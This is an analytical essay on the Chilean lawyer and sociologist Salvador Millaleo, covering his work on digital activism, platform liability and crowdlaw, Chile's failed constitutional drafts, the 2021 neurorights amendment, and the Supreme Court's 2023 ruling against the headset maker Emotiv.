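# Salvador Millaleo and the regulation of neurotechnology and AI in Chile

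## Who is Salvador Millaleo, and what has he written on technology and law?

Salvador Millaleo Hernández is a Chilean lawyer and sociologist who teaches at the law faculty of the Universidad de Chile in Santiago. He is Mapuche, a member of Chile's largest Indigenous people, and has held public posts dealing mostly with Indigenous rights and human rights. Since at least 2011 he has also written about the internet, mainly about how protest movements use it and who controls it.

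In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity against the misuse of neurotechnology (devices and methods that record or alter activity in the brain or nervous system). In May 2024 the government sent Congress a bill on AI. Chilean lawyers disagree about whether new rights over the mind ("neurorights") and rules graded by risk are the right tools. Millaleo's training would suit him to that debate, but he does not seem to have published on it, which limits what anyone can say about his position.

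### Career

Millaleo finished his law studies at the Universidad de Chile in 1999 and received a doctorate in sociology from the University of Bielefeld in Germany in 2009. *La ciberpolítica de los movimientos sociales en Chile* (Millaleo Hernández, 2011) is an essay on the online politics of social movements. According to its biographical note, he worked at the Universidad de Chile's centre for computer law and taught at the Universidad Diego Portales, and his fields included the sociology of technology, the sociology of law and the politics of identity. By 2015 he was signing his work as a professor of law at the Universidad de Chile.

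According to an undated profile by Digitally Connected, a network concerned with young people and digital media, Millaleo also advised on legislation in the National Congress and sat on the citizens' council that observed an attempt to write a new constitution.

In August 2019 the Senate appointed Millaleo to the council of the National Human Rights Institute (INDH), a public body that monitors abuses and can take cases to court. Mass protests broke out two months later. *Salvador Millaleo sobre la crisis de derechos humanos en Chile* (Cea, 2019), an interview from that December, records his account of the police response. By the end of November the INDH had filed 476 criminal complaints for torture and cruel treatment on behalf of 568 people. Millaleo drew on the institute's figures but said that he spoke for himself, since only its director, Sergio Micco, spoke for the council. Likewise,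 the INDH's positions are not necessarily his.

His term on the INDH council ran from 2019 to 2025, though he may not have served all of it. In 2022 he became the government's coordinator of Indigenous affairs, under the interior minister, Izkia Siches, and by 29 April he had resigned. La Tercera's *Asuntos indígenas* attributed the resignation to differences with Siches's team over the conflict in La Araucanía, the southern region at the centre of Mapuche land claims. The Clinic's *Salvador Millaleo, coordinador de Asuntos Indígenas del Gobierno, presentó su renuncia* also reported disagreements with the minister. Relations had cooled after her visit in March to the community of Temucuicui, where her party was met with gunfire. La Tercera already called him a former INDH councillor, so he may have given up the seat to enter government, but the dates do not confirm this. The law faculty promoted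 him to associate professor in March 2025.

### What he has published

He writes about Indigenous peoples and the internet, but seldom about both together. On Indigenous peoples, *Salvador Millaleo*, his author page on the French journal platform Cairn.info, lists a 2023 article in the journal *Multitudes* about the Mapuche and their invisibility, and a publications list from the Universidad Alberto Hurtado (2026) includes a 2025 work written with Hugo Rojas and Miriam Shaftoe. His work on the internet includes the 2011 essay, several short books on digital activism, a 2015 article on platforms, and a co-authored 2024 article on crowdlaw, the use of digital tools to let citizens contribute to lawmaking. Much of his work uses the sociology of law as a method, and he tends to ask how a rule affects power relations before asking whether it is valid.

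In the 2011 essay, Millaleo considers whether the internet had widened political debate in Chile. After the dictatorship, a few owners still controlled most of the mass media. Television, the medium Chileans trusted most, gave little space to women, Indigenous peoples and residents of poor neighbourhoods, and misrepresented them. Online platforms might offer these groups a public space of their own, but Millaleo takes seriously the sceptics' worry that educated and well-connected people would benefit most. He then looks at two campaigns.

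One is the secondary school strike of 2006. Students coordinated it by text message and MSN Messenger, published their own version of events on photo blogs, and filmed marches and occupations. Television later used some of their footage. The other is the fight over Barrancones, a coal-fired power station planned near the nature reserves of Punta de Choros. A regional commission approved the project on 24 August 2010 by 15 votes to 4. Within hours the protest spread across Twitter and Facebook, and crowds marched in Santiago and Valparaíso. Two days later the government announced that the plant would be built elsewhere.

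Millaleo mostly resists reading this as a victory for social media. A local movement had been fighting the power stations since 2007, with professional advice on strategy, and had handed the president 27,000 signatures eight days before the vote. He concludes that the platforms did not create a mass movement by themselves in either case, and that both movements treated the online space as a way of occupying the street. He also has reservations about the quality of the debate. The students' network was fragmentary and short-lived as a forum, and the Barrancones campaign spread shared emotion more than deliberation.

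He chose both campaigns because they had succeeded, and he defines success as visibility, with concrete results secondary. He also grants that failed digital campaigns outnumber effective ones. The essay is therefore decent evidence that online tools can help an organised group be heard, but it offers almost no basis for estimating how often this happens.

Millaleo's next books are on the same subject. In *Activismo digital en Chile* (2013), he and Velasco catalogued citizens' initiatives and forms of protest. Later that year, he and Cárcamo published *Medios sociales y acción colectiva en Chile*, on social media and collective action. The reference list in *Opinión pública contemporánea* includes two more books by Millaleo and Cárcamo from 2014, one on how the political system handled digital activism and one on activism abroad.

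### Platforms as private police

Millaleo Hernández's most substantial legal work on technology is the article *Los intermediarios de Internet como agentes normativos* (2015). He defines an intermediary as any firm that carries out or facilitates dealings between other people online, including access providers, hosts, search engines, payment services and social networks. He explains how these firms came to regulate their users and why states wanted them to.

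In the 1990s many writers held that no state could govern the internet. Millaleo answers them with the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that a system's design regulates conduct, as law, markets and social norms do, because code determines what a user can do. Code takes effect in advance and across borders, while a court acts afterwards and within a territory. Early on, technicians and users settled much of the design among themselves. As fewer companies came to write the code, the network became easier to govern, contrary to what the early writers had predicted, because a government could put pressure on a few firms with assets and a known address instead of pursuing millions of anonymous users. Millaleo calls this arrangement co-regulation, in which the state sets the purpose and keeps the power to intervene, and the company carries out that purpose through its technical control.

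Legal liability puts pressure on intermediaries to control what their users post. Early statutes limited that liability because legislators feared that a company answerable for its users' speech would censor it. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 gave intermediaries broad immunity for what their users posted, and the European Union's e-commerce directive of 2000 protected those that did not know of illegal material or removed it once they did. Millaleo finds that courts and governments are retreating from these protections. In India, guidelines of 2011 gave a platform 36 hours to act on a complaint, and platforms usually took the material down without much question. When hubpages.com refused to remove a blogger's attack on a guru, a Delhi court lifted its immunity and ordered it to watch for further defamation of the same man.

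The cases Millaleo cites show that the law on platform liability did not move in only one direction. In 2008 a Paris court ordered the owner of a news aggregator, fuzz.fr, to pay an actor €1,000 over a link to gossip about his love life, plus €1,500 in costs. In 2011 France's Court of Cassation treated the site as only a host and therefore not liable. Brazil passed a law in 2014 to strengthen platforms' immunity after a court had made Google compensate a 13-year-old for insults on a social network.

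His best argument is about privacy. If platforms are legally responsible for invasions of privacy, they have a reason to inspect what users send, collect more data about them and keep it longer, all of which would reduce the privacy the law is meant to protect.

Millaleo presents all this as a growth of criminal liability in particular, but the evidence for that is thinner. The Indian, Brazilian and fuzz.fr rulings were civil, as was the English defamation case he relies on. The clearest criminal examples are a South African film and publications statute and the German conviction of a CompuServe manager over child pornography in discussion groups. An appeal court overturned that conviction in 1999. But the broader claim, that legal pressure turns platforms into a private police force, does not depend on whether the pressure comes from civil or criminal law.

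Two passages come near the later debates on AI. In one he describes filters that learn from a user's past searches and then decide what the user sees next. Firms say that these serve people's preferences, and he thinks they often shape them instead. In the other he observes that governments justify control of the network by labelling certain conduct a social risk. It is tempting to read this as an early objection to risk-based regulation, meaning rules whose strictness depends on the harm that a use of a technology may cause. I̶t̶ ̶w̶o̶u̶l̶d̶

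 be a stretch, because the risks he has in mind are ones that states attribute to users, whereas rules of that kind bind the people who build and deploy systems. What the article does support is a general attitude: fundamental rights set the limits of control over the network, and he expected Chile to face the same tension between access and control.

### Indigenous rights, neurorights and AI

His work on Indigenous rights touches on technology only in relation to the visibility of police violence. In the 2019 interview with Cea, he said that the police violence then shocking the country was already familiar from the repression of Mapuche protest, though over a smaller area. He reported that Mapuche leaders were saying the police now treated other Chileans as they had long treated the Mapuche, and that the other Chileans had managed to make people see it. He said social media had helped show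 how the violence unfolded but also carried rumours and false reports, and he based his own conclusions on what human rights bodies had checked through visits to hospitals and police stations. The conversation was about policing, and he made these remarks in passing. Neither the 2011 essay nor the 2015 article discusses Indigenous peoples' control over data about them, or any duty to consult them about new technology.

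Web searches turn up no article, interview or recorded statement by Millaleo on neurorights or AI, though a newspaper column could still exist. Students at his university have written on both subjects, but with other supervisors as far as the records show. Alcayaga García wrote *Neuroderechos* (2024) under David Ibaceta Medina, and the repository entry for *Proyecto de ley que regula la inteligencia artificial en Chile* (2024), a thesis on the AI bill, names Claudio Magliona, apparently as supervisor. Millaleo is named in the same way on *Modelos regulatorios de intermediación de contenidos en plataformas digitales*, a thesis about copyright on digital platforms. His 2015 article also deals with intermediaries, but it left copyright aside because other researchers had already concentrated on it.

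### How Chilean law protects rights and makes statutes

Article 19 of the Chilean constitution is the country's main list of rights, set out in 26 numbered parts. Number 1, which the neurorights amendment extended, protects life and physical and psychological integrity. Number 4 protects private life and, since 2018, personal data. Number 26 forbids legislators from impairing the essence of a right when they regulate it.

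Article 20 gives many of these rights a fast remedy, the *recurso de protección* (protection action). If an illegal or arbitrary act or omission harms or threatens a listed right, the person affected, or someone acting for them, can file with a court of appeals. The defendant may be a public body or a private company. Supreme Court rules allow 30 days to file, and the claimant doesn't need a lawyer to do so. The court asks the defendant for a report and can then order whatever it thinks necessary to restore the right. The losing side can appeal to the Supreme Court.

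The action covers numbers 1 and 4 but leaves out some social rights, such as social security. A claimant who wants damages must bring a separate suit. A Chilean judgment binds only the parties to the case, so a win against one company does not create a rule for the rest of its industry, and general rules have to come from Congress.

A bill starts as a message from the president or as a motion signed by up to ten deputies or five senators. Only the president can propose certain measures, including taxes and new public agencies, so a motion cannot set up a regulator by itself. Each bill keeps the same bulletin number throughout. In the chamber where it begins, a committee studies the bill, the full chamber votes on the general idea, and members then propose changes and vote on the details. The other chamber repeats the process. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the first chamber. If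 the two cannot agree, a joint committee with equal numbers from each looks for a compromise. The president can then sign the bill or return it with objections within 30 days.

Constitutional amendments follow much the same path as ordinary bills but need more votes. In 2021, a change to the chapter on rights required two-thirds of the sitting members of each chamber, and a 2022 reform lowered this to four-sevenths. *Neuroderecho analisis de la ley no 21383*, another thesis in the university's repository, examines bulletin 13.827, which became the neurorights amendment, and bulletin 13.828, an ordinary bill meant to supply the detailed rules.

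## What has he argued about digital participation, and what became of digital rights in the new constitution?

Millaleo's 2015 article was about companies that make rules for their users, and he later turned to websites where citizens help make rules for the state. In *Crowdlaw y parlamento digital en procesos de creación de normas*, Soto Barrientos, Fuentes Bravo and Millaleo Hernández (2024) argue that such sites strengthen democracy only if clear rules govern the deliberation and the results have a real effect on the law. It is unclear who wrote which part.

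### What crowdlaw asks of citizens

The authors take their definition of crowdlaw from two of its theorists, José Luis Martí and Beth Noveck. It covers the ways a law-making body draws on collective intelligence by collecting data, collaborating with the public and drafting with it. Older channels mostly passed citizens' views on to politicians. Crowdlaw aims to give people some control over the decision and is used to gather expertise and facts more than opinions. People can take part at any stage, from identifying a problem to judging how a law has worked. A digital parliament is a legislature that has adopted such tools and written rules for them.

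Many scholars doubt that citizens are capable of this. David Sears argued that people's political preferences are unstable, and Cass Sunstein argued that a group that deliberates tends to end up with a more extreme version of the view it started with. Ilya Somin thinks many voters don't know how government works. Much of the public also does not want to deliberate. One common answer is the mini-public, a small group, usually chosen by lot, that studies a question before giving a view. But a website open to millions cannot prepare each visitor in that way. Soto Barrientos and his co-authors don't settle these doubts but treat them as a reason to design participation carefully, and most of their evidence is about design.

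### Chile's Congress online

The Chilean Senate was early to adopt digital participation. From 2003 to 2020, it ran Senador Virtual, a site where registered users could vote on pending bills, comment on them and suggest changes. Staff put each bill into plain language and afterwards sent the committee in charge a short report. Registered users rose from 4,017 in 2003 to 135,979 in 2018. By the end of 2015, they had cast 222,759 votes on 237 bills, or about 940 per bill, which is low for a national legislature.

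Soto Barrientos and colleagues could not establish what the committees did with any of this. They cite a Brazilian researcher, Cristiano Soares de Faria, who found too little evidence to link users' suggestions to the laws that senators passed. They also cite a United Nations report, according to which even some members of Congress had never heard of the site. A possible reason, according to a presentation published by ParlAmericas, a network of legislatures in the Americas, is that the Senate had assigned no staff or money to processing the contributions. The contributions may have deserved more attention, since a review of comments up to 2018 found that 76.4 per cent contained an argument and 65 per cent added information to the debate.

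The replacement, Congreso Virtual, has firmer rules. Under Senate regulations of 2020, staff must summarise what users submit, send the summary to the committee and publish it, and the committee's report must record the result. The aim is for members to see it before they vote. But the rules don't require anyone to answer the participants, explain how to encourage reasoned debate, or require committees to invite representatives of the main currents of opinion. The authors regard the existing rules as half of what is needed.

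### Writing a constitution online

Chile tried to replace its constitution three times between 2015 and 2023. The first attempt, under President Michelle Bachelet, combined local meetings with an online form asking which values, rights, duties and institutions a new constitution should contain. The form received 90,804 individual responses, which a committee led by the UN's development programme and two universities classified. Researchers have continued to use the material, including Millaleo in a 2021 article with Constanza Ihnen and Soto on the right to education. Participants could not trace their opinions in the draft that went to Congress in March 2018, and the later attempts ignored the results.

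Millaleo's 2024 criticism was partly of a process he had helped to oversee as a member of its Citizens' Council of Observers. The government appointed the council to keep the process transparent, politically broad and free of discrimination. The classification committee presented its methods and findings to the council.

The second attempt followed the protests of 2019. In October 2020, 78 per cent of voters backed a new constitution in a plebiscite, according to the Chilean digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales. An elected Convention of 155 members began work in July 2021. A month later Millaleo and seven other academics sent it advice in *Participación ciudadana en el proceso de elaboración de una nueva Constitución* (Escudero, Heiss and colleagues, 2021). They recommended that the Convention publish the submissions it received, how it used them, and its reasons for accepting or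 rejecting proposals. They suggested digital consultations at each stage: setting the agenda, drafting, and commenting on a first draft. They also warned that responses from people who choose to take part cannot represent the whole country. They asked for methods that respected Indigenous worldviews, with separate meetings for Indigenous peoples.

The only point in the document relevant to digital rights is that whoever runs the consultations must handle participants' personal data responsibly. This is a rule for the consultations, not a proposal for the constitution. No other statement by Millaleo on digital rights in these processes has turned up.

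The eight academics had recommended a mix of methods while warning that time was short. The Convention adopted much of their general approach, perhaps too much. By 2024 Millaleo and his co-authors were calling the result a nightmare to process, because the Convention had tried to run petitions, local assemblies, mini-publics and hearings across the country within a few months.

The method that attracted most attention was the popular initiative, through which anyone could propose a constitutional clause and collect signatures for it online. If enough people signed, the drafting body had to consider it. The elected Constitutional Council that made the third attempt, in 2023, used the same device with a lower threshold. Soto Barrientos and colleagues give these figures:

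| | Convention, 2021–2022 | Council, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiatives submitted | 6,105 | 1,602 |
| Initiatives published for signature | about 2,495 | 1,306 |
| People who signed | 1,005,771 | 236,474 |
| Signatures required | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Initiatives that reached the threshold | 78 or 83, depending on the count | 31 |
| Women and men among signatories | 47.8% and 39.9% | 23% and 70.3% |

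### Does taking part change the text?

Popular initiatives sometimes made it into the constitutional drafts, though not often. The Convention put ten into its final draft, roughly one in eight of those that had reached the threshold. Its own participation office found more overlap by comparing contents, with 23 of 78 initiatives matching the draft and another 46 matching in part. But a match does not show influence, since members may have wanted the same clause anyway. In 2023 the Council formally rejected every initiative, although some wording from two of them, one on hiring in the public service and one on firefighters, was in the text for a while. Later amendments changed the hiring wording beyond recognition and removed the wording on firefighters.

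This comparison is awkward for the article's thesis, because the 2023 process had tighter rules than its predecessor but gave citizens less influence. The authors reply that Chile has learned to regulate participation without learning to guarantee its effect. That is fair up to a point, but the Council also had less time, a wearier public and a different political majority, so comparing the two cases cannot isolate the effect of the rules. It is also unclear what a guarantee could consist of, since an elected assembly can't promise to adopt what a self-selected group proposes. The 2021 advice asked for a reasoned answer, which an assembly can promise, and that more modest demand seems to deserve more weight than the article gives it.

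The foreign cases had mixed results. Brazil put a draft internet law online in 2009, received more than 800 contributions and passed the law in 2014. Millaleo had discussed this law's protection of platforms in 2015. Taiwan's vTaiwan site used software that sorted people's responses into groups and helped participants look for compromises. Its proposals were not binding, but parliament was receptive to them. Mudamos, a Brazilian app for proposing laws, collected more than 7,000 ideas in three months, but only seven met the formal requirements for a bill. The European Union lets a million citizens from at least seven countries ask for legislation, but in practice this has favoured large organisations that can afford a campaign.

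Two of the cases suggest that good rules are not enough. Oregon has a well-regulated citizens' panel that reviews ballot measures, yet its visibility and public trust in it seem to have stalled. In Finland, people who had backed an online initiative to ban fur farming lost political trust when the ban failed. Most proposals fail in any system, so more participation could easily produce more disappointment. The paper acknowledges this danger and cites the Finnish result. The only foreign case with a randomly chosen control group was a series of online meetings with members of the US Congress in 2006 and 2008. Its results might have helped settle the matter, but the paper describes only the design.

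Evidence from Argentina challenges the emphasis on official channels more directly. Camacho Onoa found that the constitutional procedure for citizens' bills had produced two laws in 24 years. Petitions on the private site Change.org led to 11 bills between 2013 and 2018, and Congress passed eight of them, though two were vetoed. The success rate would be much lower if it included the many petitions that never led to a bill. Still, public pressure through an unofficial site can evidently influence a legislature.

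### Who takes part?

In Chile, the people who proposed popular initiatives were mostly men over 30 with a completed degree. Soto Barrientos and colleagues say the balance improves among people who only supported a proposal, but by their own figures this is true for 2022 and not for 2023. In 2023, men outnumbered women three to one among signatories.

Millaleo Hernández had already raised this worry in the 2011 essay, borrowing the term "temporary elites" for the people behind successful online campaigns. Vargas, Herrera and Pari Bedoya (2022) make the related objection that crowdlaw can serve freedom and equality only if states also close the gap in internet access. Lack of time is another barrier. It was the most common reason, at 27 per cent, in a survey of 482 people who had not registered on Madrid's participation site, Decide Madrid, reported by BID, the Inter-American Development Bank.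 Another 11 per cent thought taking part was useless. If Chileans are similar, giving participation more influence would persuade some of those who stay away, but probably not the larger group who lack time.

### Digital rights in the drafts

One of the initiatives that succeeded came from the Universidad de Chile's centre for computer law, where Millaleo had once worked. The centre had set out its ideas shortly before the Convention opened, in *Constitución digital* (Zaror Miralles, 2021). Ten colleagues contributed to the paper, but Millaleo was not one of them. The paper compares privacy to a clean environment in that individuals can't secure it alone, because what one person reveals affects others. It therefore calls for a collective right to privacy as well as an individual one, and for an authority to enforce data protection. It treats internet access as a social right and argues that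 people should be able to find out what technology the state uses on them and to complain about unjust automated decisions. This last argument is the closest any of these proposals came to the later debate on AI.

The centre then turned part of this into a popular initiative on privacy, personal data and cybersecurity, which won 18,282 supporters. Álvarez Valenzuela and Zaror Miralles (2022), in *Una constitución digital para Chile*, report that the Convention adopted its essential content with some changes. This is good evidence for crowdlaw, since outsiders got new rights into a constitutional draft within months. But specialists wrote the text and the public only signed it, so the process fell short of the joint drafting that crowdlaw is meant to involve.

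The finished draft, which appears in the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Propuesta Nueva Constitución 2022* (2022), went well beyond the initiative. Its main digital provisions were these:

- Article 70 protected personal, family and community privacy. The state would need a court order to intercept private communications, including their metadata (records such as who contacted whom, and when).
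- Article 86 gave everyone a right to digital connectivity. The state had to close gaps in access and use, and to guarantee net neutrality, the principle that networks treat all traffic alike.
- Article 87 let people know, decide and control how others used their data. They could object to its use, have it corrected or deleted, and take it elsewhere.
- Article 88 created a right to digital security. Public bodies and private parties alike would have to keep the information in their systems confidential, intact and available.
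- Articles 89 and 90 added rights to a digital space free of violence and to digital education.

Workers would also have gained a right to disconnect. The Convention dropped some bolder ideas. In April 2022 its committee on knowledge and technology, the Comisión sobre Sistemas de Conocimientos (2022), had proposed that local authorities and civil society could run connectivity networks together. Article 86 kept the committee's statement that telecommunications infrastructure is of public interest, but not the shared management.

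None of these articles mentioned neurotechnology or the brain. The nearest provisions were general. Article 98 required science and technology to respect human dignity and bioethical principles, and Article 99 set up an advisory bioethics council. A lawyer might have argued that data from a brain scanner fell under Article 87, but that article had no equivalent of the neurorights amendment, which Congress had passed only months before.

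On 4 September 2022 about 62 per cent of voters rejected the draft. They had to accept or reject all 388 articles together, so the result is very weak evidence of what they thought about digital rights.

Campaigners had less room to try again in the 2023 process. The country's universities organised the public participation, according to the Secretaría Ejecutiva de Participación Ciudadana, the office in charge, but it lasted a month and changed almost nothing. The Council worked from a text by an appointed commission of experts, the *Anteproyecto de Constitución Política de la República de Chile* (2023), which guaranteed effective and permanent access to public information and let only a law passed by a special majority keep it secret. This right against official secrecy is useful both online and offline, and is much older than the computer law centre's claims. On 17 December 2023 about 56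 per cent of voters rejected the Council's draft as well.

The existing constitution therefore stayed in force, including its neurorights amendment. The rights to connectivity and digital security proposed in the 2022 draft never took effect.

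## What did Chile's neurorights amendment change, and was it needed?

The neurorights amendment, which remained in force after both draft constitutions failed, is a single paragraph at the end of article 19, number 1. It requires Congress to protect brain activity by statute, but Congress had not passed that statute by 2026. The amendment's main effect so far has been on one Supreme Court judgment about a headset, and the court could have reached most of that result under older laws.

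### Reading and altering the brain

Some neurotechnology only records brain activity. An electroencephalogram (EEG) picks up electrical activity through sensors on the head, and functional magnetic resonance imaging uses a scanner. Other devices change brain activity. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with electrodes implanted deep in the brain, and can also stimulate the brain with magnetic pulses from outside the skull. A brain–computer interface lets a person control a machine through brain activity, which could help patients who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Outside medicine, people can already buy portable EEG sets meant to measure stress and poor concentration, according to *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026).

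Two proposals for new rights date from 2017, and Reche Tello (2021) describes both in *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología*. One came from Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University in New York, and the Morningside Group, a team of scientists who met there that May. The other came from the researchers Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno. The lists overlap roughly like this:

| Concern | Yuste's group | Ienca and Andorno |
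|---|---|---|
| Who can see brain data | Mental privacy | Mental privacy |
| Staying the same person | Personal identity | Psychological continuity |
| Control of one's own decisions | Free will | Cognitive liberty |
| Harm to the user | No separate right | Mental integrity |
| Access to the technology | Equal access to enhancement | Part of cognitive liberty |
| Biased algorithms | Protection from bias | No separate right |

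Cognitive liberty covers the freedom to use neurotechnology and to refuse it. Ienca and Andorno thought existing human rights might not be enough, and proposed reinterpreting some and adding others. Yuste wanted his five proposed rights written into the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

### How five rights became one paragraph

Yuste presented his ideas in Chile in January 2019, at Congreso Futuro, a science conference. Guido Girardi, a doctor who was then a senator, took them up. On 7 October 2020 he and four other senators, from left and right, introduced both the amendment and the neuroprotection bill.

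In their motion, reprinted in the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), they listed Yuste's five rights and argued for a "right to neuroprotection". The clause they proposed was narrower. It barred any authority or individual from using technology to increase, diminish or disturb a person's physical and psychological integrity without consent, and allowed only a statute to limit this right. In *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral*, Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák (2021) warned that expressly allowing limits would make it easier to defend a law that permitted interference, because the constitution already protected integrity without any such qualification.

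By late January 2021 the senators had three rewrites to choose from. The president's version only required scientific progress to serve people and respect their lives and integrity, and did not mention the brain. Girardi wanted a right to "brain inviolability", with access to neural activity allowed only by consent and in cases set by law. He also wanted to mention mental privacy in article 19, number 4. Senator Juan Antonio Coloma wanted to protect identity and freedom against changes caused by any medical intervention. Andrés Couve, the science minister and a neuroscientist, urged the committee to include only the essentials and not to change the other rights in article 19. His ministry and the senators' advisers then merged the three versions.

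The drafters left the word "neurorights" out of the merged text, largely because they wanted a rule general enough to cover technologies nobody had thought of yet. Paulina Ramos, a bioethics lawyer at the Universidad Católica, suggested adding the word "mental" to the description of integrity. Lorena Donoso, who teaches law and technology at the Universidad de Chile, objected that judges might then read the whole paragraph as applying only to neurorights. Belisario and colleagues also cite the difficulty of defining terms such as "mind" and "thoughts". The merged text also omitted equal access to enhancement and protection from biased algorithms.

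The amendment met almost no opposition in Congress. The Senate approved the idea by 37 votes to none in December 2020 and the details by 39 to none in April 2021, and the Chamber of Deputies approved it in general by 143 to none with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues see this unanimity as a worrying sign that Congress hardly debated the matter. The Senate's record partly supports them. In December, Senator Francisco Huenchumilla voted in favour but complained that the committee should have heard specialists in constitutional law, and pointed out that the constitution already protected psychological integrity. A professor of constitutional law attended later, as did the film director Werner Herzog, who was making a documentary about neurorights laws. Millaleo, who seems to have published nothing on neurorights, is not on either of the committee's attendance lists for the amendment.

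### What the paragraph requires

The first sentence of the final text requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and physical and psychological integrity. It does not name who must comply, so it is unclear whether it binds scientists, companies or ministries. Zaror Miralles and colleagues consider this a serious defect in a right that people can enforce in court.

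The second sentence directs Congress to set, by statute, the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using science and technology on people. The statute must especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The Senate's April 2021 version was weaker because it required the statute only to tend towards protecting brain activity and did not mention restrictions. The later wording makes it harder for Congress to do very little, though it sets no deadline.

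The paragraph contains a principle and an instruction, and it is debatable whether it also contains a right. The senators put it in number 1 partly so that people could enforce it through the protection action, the fast court remedy for constitutional rights. But a claimant has to show what the other side was obliged to do, and the constitution left most of those obligations to the statute.

### The unfinished bill

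The neuroprotection bill was supposed to supply the missing rules. According to Reche Tello, the lawyer Ciro Colombara told the Senate committee that the bill's definitions would give citizens and judges a common vocabulary. The bill would require strict, specific consent before anyone used neurotechnology on a person, and would extend Law 20.120, Chile's 2006 law on scientific research in human beings, to neuroscience and neurotechnology. The Public Health Institute, which controls medical products, would authorise devices. According to La Tercera's *Neurodatos*, the bill would also give neural data the same legal status as organs, so that nobody could traffic in the data.

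Doctors soon objected to the bill. In *Efectos negativos en la investigación y el quehacer médico en Chile*, Ruiz, Ramos-Vergara and colleagues warned that a literal reading would damage both neuroscience and current treatments. The bill defined neurotechnology so broadly that it could include electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and the monitoring of patients' brains under anaesthetic. A person who has just had a stroke cannot give the express consent it required. Worse, the bill would stop patients who cannot consent from using brain–computer interfaces, which may be the only way some of them can communicate.

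This seems to be the strongest objection to the bill, but redrafting could address much of it. Law 20.120 already lets a legal representative consent to research for someone who cannot, and Girardi's own rewrite of the amendment allowed the same for access to neural activity. The objection does not apply to the amendment, which prescribes no consent rule. Ramos, who signed the doctors' warning, supported the amendment's merged text in committee.

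The Senate approved the bill in general, but Belisario and colleagues report that it is still pending, that the president has not renewed its priority in Congress, and that it is unlikely to be revived.

### Girardi against Emotiv

With no statute in place, the first big test was a court case that Girardi brought himself. The facts below come from the judgment of 9 August 2023 (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023).

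Emotiv, a company in San Francisco, sells a wireless headband called Insight. Its EEG sensors record the brain's electrical activity, from which the company derives information about the wearer's gestures, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity. Girardi bought one through Emotiv's website and received it at home on 21 March 2022. He opened an account in the company's cloud, installed its software and accepted the terms and conditions twice. He chose the free licence, which did not let him export his recordings, and Emotiv kept them on its own servers.

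He filed a protection action, alleging that Emotiv had exposed him to risks including hacking, surveillance, sale of his brain data and re-identification, in which someone traces supposedly anonymous data back to him. He also alleged that Emotiv had breached Law 19.628, the 1999 data protection statute, by keeping brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed the account. He asked the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy for users in Chile, to halt sales until it did, and to have his data deleted.

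Emotiv answered that Insight was not a medical device and that Girardi had expressly consented. It argued that he had listed hypothetical risks that any data platform faces, without showing how the company had violated his rights. It said he could have withdrawn consent at any time but never asked to, and had not replied to its emails on the subject. Emotiv also said it used only anonymised data for research, which counted as statistics and so fell outside Law 19.628.

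The Public Health Institute told the Santiago Court of Appeals that Insight needed no authorisation for sale. But the customs service reported that the device needed an import certificate and that it could find none. In May 2023 the Court of Appeals rejected the claim.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It called the amendment a direct mandate of protection, quoted the senators' motion at length and cited international texts on science and human rights. It applied Law 20.120 to the research data, which requires prior, express and informed consent to scientific research on a person. The judges held that buying a device and accepting its terms did not amount to such consent, and that anonymising the data afterwards did not make up for its absence. They added that the authorities should examine a technology of this kind before it goes on sale in Chile. They found violations of number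 1 (integrity) and number 4 (privacy), but not of the two other rights Girardi had invoked.

The court's orders were more modest than its reasoning. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data. It also ordered the Public Health Institute and customs to evaluate the device under their existing powers and ensure that its sale and data handling complied with the law. It did not suspend sales or tell Emotiv to rewrite its privacy policy.

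### Would older law have been enough?

The court almost certainly didn't need the amendment to order the deletion. Law 19.628 already gave people a right to have their data cancelled, and Emotiv did not deny that users could ask for this. Belisario and colleagues think the judges should have decided the whole case on that basis. Two years earlier, Zaror Miralles and colleagues had argued more generally that the statute defines personal data as any information about a natural person, which plainly covers a recording of someone's brain, and that such a recording would also count as sensitive data, which gets the strictest protection. Girardi had not first asked Emotiv to delete anything, which might have weakened a claim under the statute but has no bearing on whether the constitution needed amending.

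The research data are a harder case, since Emotiv could at least argue that the data statute didn't cover anonymised recordings. But the court dealt with this through Law 20.120, from 2006. Belisario and colleagues fairly criticise the court for never explaining how a system of ethical control designed for research subjects should apply to a company selling headsets. Their suggestion that the court relied on a future law instead of the existing one is wrong about Law 20.120, which had been in force for well over a decade. The missing import certificate fell under ordinary customs rules.

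The amendment probably did make a difference to the review of the device. The Public Health Institute had said that Insight needed no authorisation, but the court still told it to review the device again. *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas* (Bravo Alliende, 2024) discusses the case in relation to how far judges should defer to expert agencies. Belisario and colleagues cannot find a legal basis for the institute's new task. The amendment is the most plausible basis, because it singles out brain activity for special care, while data law mostly concerns what companies do with information they already have. However, the amendment is a mandate to Congress, which makes it an odd basis for an order to a health agency.

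The amendment was already in force when Girardi lost in the lower court and when he won in the higher one, so the different outcomes cannot show what it added.

The judgment also left open whether brain data are legally personal data, or sensitive data. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza et al., 2024) centres on this question. If a later court held that some recordings were not personal data, the amendment might protect them where Law 19.628 did not. That is a real benefit, but Congress could have achieved it by adding a line to Law 19.628. It had been working on a replacement for that law since 2017 and enacted one, Law 21.719, in December 2024.

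### New rights or new threats to old ones?

The dispute over redundancy rests on a disagreement about whether a new technology changes a right or only threatens it in a new way. Belisario and colleagues argue that a new weapon creates a new threat to life without changing the right to life, and that the same is true of devices that read thoughts and the right to privacy. They think judges should interpret existing rights to cover the new threat. Citing López Silva and Madrid (2022), they add that a second rule on the same subject could confuse interpretation.

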